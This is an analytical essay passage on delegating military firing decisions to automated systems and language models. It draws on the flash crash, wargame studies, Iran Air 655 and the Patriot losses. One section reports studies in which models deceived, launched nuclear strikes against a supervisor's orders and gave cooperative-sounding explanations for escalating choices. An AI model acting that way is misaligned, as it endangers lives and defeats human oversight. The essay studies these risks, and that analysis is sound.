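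Richardson fitted his arms race equations to military spending before the First World War and got a close match, though he used only a handful of yearly figures. He wrote that the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Two fleets following fixed rules fit that description fairly well, though most governments do not.

Both models leave out a lot. There is no natural scale for how many times larger a missile is than a burst of jamming, and real acts come in steps. The two fleets went from sonar to missiles in three replies, then stopped because one fleet had been sunk. The models also take the first provocation as given. A country known to answer every provocation tenfold might suffer fewer of them, so a high gain could prevent some conflicts while making the rest worse. Nobody knows what gains real systems would have, so the models can show what to look for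 but cannot predict whether a war would follow.

### The flash crash

Writers on military AI call a conflict that escalates out of control at machine speed a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on American stock markets on May 6, 2010. Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

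High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period, their programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading pushed up the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Some shares briefly sold for a penny. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9%, but it regained most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

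The crash resembles the case of the two fleets. Selling in proportion to volume is sensible if volume shows how many buyers there are, and reselling quickly is sensible for a firm that doesn't want to hold risky contracts. Together, these rules produced a crash that neither the fund nor the trading firms wanted, though the exact cause is still in dispute. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he never meant to fill, and American authorities held that these orders contributed to the crash.

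At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. Regulators have since added automatic pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market.

A trading halt works because every order passes through an exchange that can stop all of them at once. A firm that stops isn't put at a disadvantage, because its competitors have to stop too. No equivalent body can stop two hostile fleets. If only one fleet pauses, it may be destroyed, and a sinking can't be cancelled afterwards as a trade can. The rivals could agree on a common halt in advance, but each would have to trust that the other's software contained it.

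Even an agreed halt could lead to more firing before it takes effect. China introduced automatic halts for its stock market in January 2016 and dropped them within days, after they had twice closed the market early. Many traders apparently hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. A commander who expects firing to stop in 60 seconds has a similar reason to fire everything before then.

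The comparison with the flash crash is too pessimistic about what happens when one side halts on its own. During the crash, many trading firms' programs shut themselves off when prices moved too far, which made the crash worse by removing buyers. In an exchange of fire, a side that stops shooting normally calms things down. A state can therefore build in a halt without its rival's consent, for example by letting its fleet reply twice and then requiring an officer's approval. With both gains at 1.2, two exchanges only double the original provocation. If the attack is real, the fleet may suffer while it waits for approval.

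Designers of trading programs also get far more practice with these interactions than designers of armed fleets would. Trading programs interact all day, so their designers often see which combinations go wrong, and the losses are usually small, while two armed fleets might meet for the first time in a crisis.

### Cyberattacks from a forged sender

Automated cyber defences that strike back could attack each other even faster than fleets could, and they often have more trouble identifying their opponent. Suppose a third state takes over some of the neighbour's computers and uses them to attack the first country. The first country's system traces the attack to those computers and disables them, along with whatever else they were running. The neighbour's system detects an attack that its own side did nothing to provoke, and strikes back. Each system has correctly traced the last step of the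 attack on it, but the third state has started a conflict between the other two with little effort.

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. After several weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Some attackers also plant false clues. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. In either case, an automatic response might have hit the wrong country long before investigators identified the attackers.

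Low gains give some protection against a first attack forged by a third party, because the exchange dies out if the product of the gains is below 1. The country that received the first reply has still suffered an attack it did nothing to provoke.

### Language models in place of fixed rules

Engineers can write fixed rules down and trace them. They have no such list of replies to inspect for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because it generates an answer to whatever description of the situation it receives. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), developers are already building, testing or selling agents based on such models for combining sensor data and managing battles. Those agents are for use in wars already under way, but researchers have also simulated what might happen if language models ran whole countries in a crisis.

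*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. Eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarized the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use and calculated an average for each country and day.

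All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most in the scenario with no opening incident, from 10.15 to 26.02. Most of the other rises between the first and last day were too small to be statistically significant. Sudden jumps in escalation worried the researchers more, because they found no pattern that would have predicted them.

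GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but each run contained hundreds of actions, so this averaged more than one strike per run. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down, but they did not test this.

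Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small open model, Mistral 7B, to find out whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76, a 57% reduction. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

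The result is encouraging because the changes were easy to make and had large effects on a model with little safety training. But scores still rose over the two weeks under every treatment. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear strikes fell from an average of 0.08 per country per run to zero, but ten runs are too few to show that they would remain at zero.

The experiment also gave the calming prompt to all eight countries, but a real state can write the prompt only for its own model. In terms of the escalation model, the prompt lowered every country's gain at once. Its effect would probably have been smaller if only one country had received it.

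### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation so far. Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, they write an assessment of the situation, forecast the rival's next move and announce an intention. They then simultaneously choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions need not match their announcements.

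The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Actions at the nuclear level carry a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that has the accident learns that the increase was accidental.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating option they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of their moves. After one side had acted at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

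The results depended heavily on which systems played each other. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated past the use of tactical weapons, and Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. Each pairing played this scenario only once, so the differences might be due to chance, but they match what the model of gains predicts. A restrained system keeps a crisis small when it faces another restrained system, but may fail to against an aggressive one.

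GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost every match against the other two models, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Tests without a deadline would have missed this behaviour. This is perhaps the most worrying result for an automated trigger, because states would build one for situations with very little time.

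In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a campaign of tactical strikes limited to military targets. The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war also came from the accident rule, whereas Gemini chose one deliberately. 86% of the games had at least one accident. A rival that sees only the result cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, much as the neighbour's vehicles could not distinguish a warning shot from a near miss.

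### Whether models keep to stated limits

The limits Payne described were mostly the models' own tendencies. Claude often threatened a strategic attack but never chose one, and GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war even when it was losing. Neither result shows how a model would respond to an explicit order, such as never to fire without permission.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Nuclear Deployed*. They simulated 12 models acting as agents in high-stakes situations, where the possible actions included a nuclear strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce these risks.

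Even rare disobedience would matter in a system that can start a conflict. If a model obeyed an order to ask first in 99% of crises, the chance that it would disobey at least once in 100 crises would be about 63%. The simulations were artificial, and newer models may obey more reliably, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a command alone.

However, a state need not rely on the model to follow an "ask first" instruction in its prompt. Engineers can lock the missile so that it launches only with an officer's code, as Perimeter's missiles needed unlock codes from outside. The model can then recommend a launch but not carry one out. This removes the danger Xu and colleagues found, unless the model obtains the code or persuades the officer to use it. It also gives up the speed that was the reason for automating.

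### Why a simulation may mislead

The rules of Payne's games may explain part of the escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and victory depended on territory, not on how many people had died. Models could see the results of earlier turns, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. A human player might do the same in a board game without wanting a nuclear war. But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played by the same rules and often lost rather than escalate.

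Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the incentive even stronger. Nine models advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource, where a launch guaranteed victory and retaliation was impossible. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was already winning comfortably. The same model used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of the open-ended games it played in Payne's study. Either result alone would give a badly wrong idea of how GPT-5.2 behaves.

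Small changes in wording also affected how often models launched. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English but in none in Japanese, although the two prompts were meant to be identical in substance. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%. In Japanese, the model often raised moral concerns about killing millions of people, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the launch rates come from models that had been told nothing was real.

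Most of these experiments also lack a human comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using four exercises that instructors had already run with American business students. Six models received the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions. They made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round and between 16% and 33% in the second. Every model's choices became significantly more severe between the rounds, but the students' choices generally did too. At least some of the escalation in such exercises therefore probably comes from the story and the list of options. The comparison is limited, though, because the human participants were students rather than ministers and none of the exercises involved a nuclear crisis.

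The models in that study also explained their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices grew harsher. An officer who read only the explanations could have missed the change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose nuclear options much less often when asked single questions instead of playing a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

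Nuclear use in 1.9% of answers looks very different from nuclear use in 95% of games, but Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it even if neither side reacted to the other. The remaining gap between 45% and 95% could come from the sides provoking each other, from the scoring, or from the use of different models.

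The models' answers also depended on details that a real system would contain. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. A navy that described every approaching ship to its model as a possible threat to national survival might make its system respond more strongly without realizing it.

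The same model also often gave different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts. An engineer who had both fleets' fixed rules could trace the path from sonar to missiles before it happened. With these models, the engineer could predict only a range of possible exchanges and roughly how likely each one was, even with a complete copy of the neighbour's software.

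## Does delegation remove human error or move it into the design?

Governments consider automating the decision to fire partly because officers get tired, frightened and confused. A common objection is that officers are not the only people who make mistakes. It runs like this:

1. People write the trigger, set its threshold and draft the standing protocol.
2. People make mistakes and have biases.
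3. The machine carries out what people have written.
4. So the machine's behaviour still contains people's mistakes and biases.

RYAN is a good example of human error moving into the design. Its computer model wasn't subject to fatigue or fear, but it was built on its designers' premise that a stronger United States would attack.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not support the stronger claim critics often want to make, that delegation merely relocates human error and so gains a state nothing. An officer can err by following a bad rule or by misapplying a good one. Delegation passes the bad rule on to the machine but removes the officer's misapplication, because the machine does not panic. The argument does not establish how much of the total error is of each kind.

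### What changes when an error moves

The designers of the underwater fleet have months or years to consult lawyers, argue about hard cases and run trials, with no warship approaching. An officer on watch has only minutes, but knows about the ships that are actually there. The officer may have heard that one of them radioed an hour ago about a broken rudder, or that the two presidents settled their dispute last night. The designers could allow for such facts only if they had anticipated them.

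Delegation also changes who makes the judgment. A naval officer has spent years judging how other crews behave at sea, whereas a contractor's engineers who have never been to sea may set the fleet's threshold. Several teams may also each write part of the system without any team seeing the whole.

An officer's mistake usually happens once, while a design error recurs in every copy of the system. This is not always worse. Suppose ten ships each meet one ambiguous aircraft, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of wrongly firing. The chance that at least one ship fires is about 10%, but the chance that two or more do is only 0.4%. Now suppose all ten ships run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it fire on such aircraft. The chance of any wrong launch is only 1%, but if one ship fires, they all do. A state that mainly fears starting a war might prefer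 the software, because a single wrong launch may be enough to start one. But faulty software would keep firing on such aircraft until somebody found the fault.

An officer can also correct an error on the spot, as Petrov did when he disbelieved the equipment. Engineers correct faults later, but once they find one in the software, they can fix it in every vehicle within days, faster than any navy can change the habits of a thousand officers.

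### The case for machines without bias

*Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (MacIntosh, 2014) makes the most ambitious case for delegation. MacIntosh argues that the rule of law is meant to apply the same principles impartially to everyone, but the people who enforce it are biased and weak-willed, get tired, and cannot work out everything their principles imply. Robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". On this view, a state that cares about the law should want machines to apply it wherever they can.

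In the later article, MacIntosh answers those who demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. MacIntosh argues that we would choose a good robot that would kill only people who deserved it over a bad person who would kill someone who did not. On this view, what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever decides. MacIntosh adds that people often see most clearly when they plan, before the confusion of battle, and that engineers could copy a machine's good moral judgement into other machines.

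If some error is unavoidable, design errors may be the better kind to have, because people can look for them in calm conditions and correct them in every machine at once. This is a strong reply to the argument that delegation only moves human error into the design.

However, the choice between a bad person and a good robot assumes that somebody has built the good robot. MacIntosh accepts that the limits of current technology affect what a state can responsibly delegate, and thinks perception is harder to automate than law or morality. The hardest skills to automate are the ones we share with animals, such as being aware of a situation and identifying the things in it. This is a problem for triggers, because deciding whether an attack has begun is largely a matter of identification.

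One of MacIntosh's own examples shows the difficulty. An automated system defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that do not send a civilian identification signal. MacIntosh reasons that nothing needs to be above a carrier, so anything there is an enemy. But the carrier's own aircraft have to land on it, so the rule needs an exception for them, which depends on identification equipment that sometimes fails.

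Phillips remarks that it is hard to imagine a sufficiently competent autonomous system, free of human influence, starting the Iraq War. This is plausible if the trigger required an armed attack or clear preparations for one. Iraq in 2003 would not have met that condition, and leaders could not have substituted another reason for war without openly changing the rule. But nobody could build a system free of human influence. The same government that started the war would have chosen the system's indicators, and intelligence agencies that wrongly believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons would have supplied its data. If officials had made possession of those weapons the trigger, the system would have started the war because of the agencies' false belief.

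Phillips also expects stable democracies to surround autonomous weapons with an immense bureaucracy that guards against their rash use. The history of the Patriot missile is one test of that expectation.

### Iran Air Flight 655

No machine has yet started a war, so the best evidence comes from cases in which a crew fired after fighting had begun. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

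The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft at once, recorded its sensor data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. According to the tapes, the airliner stayed inside its air corridor, climbed the whole way and sent a civilian identification code. But the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them.

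The first misreading was of the aircraft's identity. An operator selected the airliner on the screen and queried it with the ship's identification equipment, which sends a radio signal and reads the coded reply. The equipment accepted replies from only one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand as the aircraft approached, but the area stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to F-14s, and the operator attributed the reply to the airliner.

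The second error concerned altitude. A petty officer kept announcing, and by the end was yelling, that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they already believe. The captain decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. During that time, one of the ship's guns jammed and the ship heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots.

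Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This supports MacIntosh, since the data were largely right and frightened people misread them. The mistake was also particular to one crew. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same airliner and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch.

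A machine with accurate data might still have fired. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and doubted that the misreadings were decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It had taken off from an airfield the military used, it was heading straight for the ship during a gunfight, and it had not answered repeated warnings. An attacker could also have used a civilian code or flown in a civilian corridor.

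Everything on Crowe's list was true of the real airliner. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the distress frequency. A trigger that fired on any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and did not respond to warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 without misreading anything. A trigger that also required the aircraft to be descending would have held fire, but it would miss an attacker that stayed high, and Crowe thought that even at 13,000 feet the aircraft was low enough to carry out an attack.

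In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark*, and American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. People designing such a trigger in the months that followed would have had these events in mind and would probably have set a low threshold.

The captain did better than a simple rule in one respect. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. A system with a fixed 20-mile trigger would have fired then. Waiting gave the crew more time to notice their mistake, but they did not notice it.

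The crew's misreadings in 1988 were partly due to the design of their equipment. Aegis could not show altitude on the large screens that the captain watched, and the identification equipment did not follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the navy look at changing both.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In both cases the system misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification.

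The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The designers had written very broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

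The Tornado did not answer the identification query, most likely because of a power failure that may not have shown up in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes into it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. People made these errors while deploying the battery, not while designing it or deciding to fire, and a fully automatic Patriot would have had the same gaps.

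If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

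The second loss came on April 2, when two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced both losses to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which studied the losses at a general's request. Several tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and crews did not learn of it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors but never tested whether they could.

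According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The British inquiry says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. In ten seconds, even a well-trained crew could probably have done little more than accept the machine's classification.

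The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a further assumption in the design. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were only nine engagements of enemy missiles, amid 41,000 coalition flights. Because the designers had wrongly assumed a heavy attack, a low error rate became a serious one. The two wrong engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of all engagements. In an attack by 900 missiles, they would have made up about 0.2%.

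People found the Patriot's classification problem in peacetime, but the bureaucracy that Phillips counts on did not get it fixed. This also counts against the hope that people will find design errors in calm conditions and correct them everywhere at once. After the war, the Army tested new software meant to address many of the problems. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and that the request to release the software mostly ignored the failings of crews and training.

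An earlier Patriot failure shows that even a fast correction can come too late. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A report by Congress's auditors, quoted in the AI Incident Database, blamed a software error that made the tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. The designers had expected batteries to move every few hours, but this one had been running for about 100 hours. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. An armed fleet that stays at sea for months could develop the same kind of fault, and no operator would anticipate it.

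### How much a crew is worth

Taking the crew out of the firing decision would have removed some of the errors in these two cases but not others.

| Error | Who made it | Would automation have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that a climbing airliner was descending | The crew, in the last minute | Yes |
| Attributing a reply from the airport to the airliner | The crew, with equipment that made the mistake easy | Only if the software matched replies to the right aircraft |
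| Treating a silent, approaching aircraft as hostile | Commanders, when they set the rules | No |
| Using very broad criteria for a missile | The Patriot's designers | No |
| Sending a battery to war without identification codes | The people who deployed it | No |
| Firing before the track could change | The crew, following its training | Only if the protocol included a delay |

A simple model helps to weigh the two kinds of error. Let *r* be the share of encounters in which the written rule gives the wrong answer. A crew that supervises the rule corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The total error rate with the crew is:

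*r*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*)*s*

Without the crew, the error rate is the rule's own error rate, *r*. Suppose the crew corrects 90% of the rule's mistakes but wrongly overrides one in 500 of its correct decisions. If the rule is wrong once in 100 encounters, the crew reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.3%. If the rule is wrong only once in 1,000, the crew doubles the error rate, from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The crew reduces errors overall if the rule is wrong more often than about once in 450 encounters.

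The crew of the *Vincennes* introduced an error, if Fogarty was right that the ship's data alone might have led the captain to hold fire. Petrov caught a mistake made by a machine. Training had left the Patriot crews almost never catching such mistakes. A crew that catches only a tenth of the rule's mistakes is worth having only when the rule is wrong more often than about once in 50 encounters.

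A military that trains its crews to trust the system will find that they rarely improve on it, and may conclude that it can do without them. That comparison is misleading, because the training made the crews less useful without making the system's rule any better. The Defense Science Board instead recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Newer systems could lower *c* further. Erskine and Miller warn that people who think a language model can reflect and seek the truth will defer to it even more than they already do to computers. An operator may find it harder to overrule a fluent explanation than a symbol on a radar screen.

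The model gives all errors equal weight, but a crew might mostly prevent false launches while causing missed attacks, or the reverse. A state would have to weight the two kinds of error by the harm they do, as in the rule for firing.

### Errors that nobody wrote

The relocation argument also assumes that the machine follows rules people wrote. The Patriot did, but not every system does. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back when play was open-ended and used nuclear weapons when there was a deadline. It acquired this behaviour in training, without any engineer telling it to act this way.

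Other errors arise between systems, as when the two underwater fleets followed their designers' rules exactly and one sank the other.

A defender of the relocation argument can reply that the human error was to use an unpredictable system at all. That may be right, but it makes the argument much less useful. Since people built every machine, every machine failure would count as relocated human error, and the argument could not help us tell which systems are worth building. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies, because reviewers can find an overly broad missile criterion by reading the specification, but they can't find behaviour that isn't in it that way.

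Delegation can therefore reduce a state's errors or increase them. A machine will not panic as the petty officer did, but it may do something that no officer or designer would have chosen.

### When the move is an improvement

Moving errors to the design stage helps most when designers can anticipate the relevant facts and sensors can measure them, such as whether an object is heading for a ship at three times the speed of sound. It helps less when the system must judge whether two warships mean to start a war, which may depend on a speech someone gave that morning.

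The written rule must also be good enough that a well-trained crew would do more harm than good by supervising it. In the model, this means *r* is less than *s*/(*c* + *s*). A state should estimate *c* from crews that have practised questioning the system, because crews trained to obey the system will make any rule look better than it is.

Conditions at the time of use have to match those the designers expected, or someone has to notice that they don't. The Patriot's designers expected many missiles and short periods of operation. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery ran for days, and in 2003 there were few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. Someone needs to compare actual conditions with those the system was designed for before switching it on, and needs the authority to leave it off.

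People who find a fault must be able to get it fixed. The Army's testers knew about the Patriot's misclassifications long before 2003, but their knowledge didn't prevent any deaths because they had no power to hold back the system until someone fixed the problem.

Finally, the state must be able to survive the first mistake and learn from it. Engineers can correct every copy of a system at once, but often only after one copy has gone wrong. If an interceptor destroys a friendly aircraft, two people may die, and the army can change the software before the next flight. If the underwater fleet sinks two warships by mistake, its designers may find the fault within a week, but by then the countries could be at war.

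## Who has decided when the system fires

If the underwater fleet sinks two warships by mistake, people will want to know who is to blame. Even when such a system gets everything right, it is unclear who decided to use force. Phillips imagines a country at peace that knows armed groups abroad mean to attack it. It has switched on an autonomous system, with one part that gathers intelligence and another that can attack. One day the system combines several pieces of information, from more data than any analyst could read, and identifies an imminent attack. The threat is real, and diplomacy could not have removed it. The system attacks at once. It may notify the armed forces, but they have no time to respond and could not change its course anyway. It distinguishes fighters from civilians and kills as few people as possible, without losing anyone on its own side.

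Phillips admits that events are unlikely to go so well. The case removes the practical objections to test whether anything is still wrong. Phillips thinks something is, and asks, "Who went to war here?" The government had asked for protection from threats in general, but no human decided to attack this group on this day. The answer also matters in practice, because the laws of war protect prisoners and civilians in an armed conflict, and Phillips finds it unclear whether a machine's attack on such a group would legally begin one.

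### Legitimate authority

The usual test of legitimate authority is whether a state represents its citizens and other states recognise it. Private individuals and failed states fail this test, however good their cause. Phillips argues that a fully autonomous system also fails it. If the government takes no part in the decision to go to war, the war does not express the will of the state, so it is unjust even if the threat was real.

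The obvious reply is that the government gave its authority in advance. It did not foresee this particular threat, but a government that posts soldiers on a border does not foresee each raid either. The international rules on state responsibility treat the acts of a state's organs as the state's own, even when they exceed their instructions. Phillips answers that the keenest defenders of autonomous weapons, such as MacIntosh, cannot use this reply. MacIntosh wants machines to enforce the law impartially, whatever any government wants, and so cannot also say that they carry out a government's will. This objection is fair against MacIntosh, but a defence ministry can say that its fleet carries out a policy of self-defence that the government adopted and could drop.

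Phillips's other argument is harder to answer. It comes from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, who holds that the society in whose name a state fights must be able to veto the war. Benbaji extends the veto to the people the war is supposed to benefit. If Kuwaitis had objected to the American war to free Kuwait from Iraq, their objection would have been good evidence against it, because they could best judge what liberation was worth to them. Similarly, if the public objects to its own leaders' war, those leaders may be fighting for private reasons. If an automated attack is over before anyone hears of it, neither group can veto it.

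A society could use its veto earlier, by refusing to let the government switch the system on or by requiring parliament to renew its approval every year. But members of parliament would be voting before they knew who the attacker was or what the circumstances were. In January, for example, they could not know that warships arriving in June would belong to a neighbour whose new government had just offered talks.

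Human defenders often leave the public no time for a veto either. When a frigate's crew shoots at an incoming missile, the public can object only to what the government does next. The lack of time for a veto is therefore a weak objection to a system that only intercepts missiles, but a much stronger one to a system whose first action may commit the country to a war. The underwater fleet is closer to the second kind, because a neighbour that has just lost two ships may retaliate before the public can object.

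Phillips also reports the view of the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who would drop the authority requirement. She argues that a war that has a just cause and meets the other conditions is just even without a proper authority. On her view, Phillips's ideal case would be a just war even though nobody declared it.

This seems right about the ideal case, because Phillips stipulates that the threat is real. An actual government would know only that the evidence had crossed a threshold, and the alarm might well be false. So even someone who agrees with Fabre has reason to want a veto, as a safeguard against error rather than a source of legitimacy.

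### Whether these are the right principles

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, doubt that the principles for going to war are suited to judging autonomous weapons. One of the two objections they examine is that the weapons reduce the deaths and expense of war and so make it more frequent, which critics treat as a failure of proportionality. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that nobody can calculate how a weapon will affect a series of future wars. They add that people on both sides of the debate confuse precision, a property of a weapon, with proportionality, a judgement about a war.

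The other objection is that leaders who expect few casualties will fight before trying other means, which would violate the principle of last resort. Blanchard and Taddeo blame the leaders, who would violate the principle whatever weapons they used. They regard legitimate authority as unrelated to the weapons a state uses during a war. They conclude only that philosophers must first understand how autonomous weapons change war itself, not that these weapons are acceptable.

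Their argument is convincing for weapons that leaders use after deciding to fight, but it fits a preset trigger badly. The fleet's first missile may start the war, and no leader considers at that moment whether force is a last resort. Someone has to consider that earlier, when writing the trigger or switching the fleet on. Renic does apply principles of this kind to AI, asking whether force has a reasonable prospect of success and how likely it is to escalate. Renic thinks that people who expect AI to answer these questions well overestimate how much anyone can foresee in war, although both questions are about probability and so look well suited to software.

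### What the law excuses

Even if the attack counts as the state's own act, it may still be lawful. That depends on the standard of care, meaning how hard a state must try to get the facts right. Under strict liability, a state breaks the law if it uses force in self-defence when there was no attack, however careful it was. On the rival view, it does not break the law if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, meaning that it really believed an attack was under way or imminent and that a reasonable state with the same information could have believed it too.

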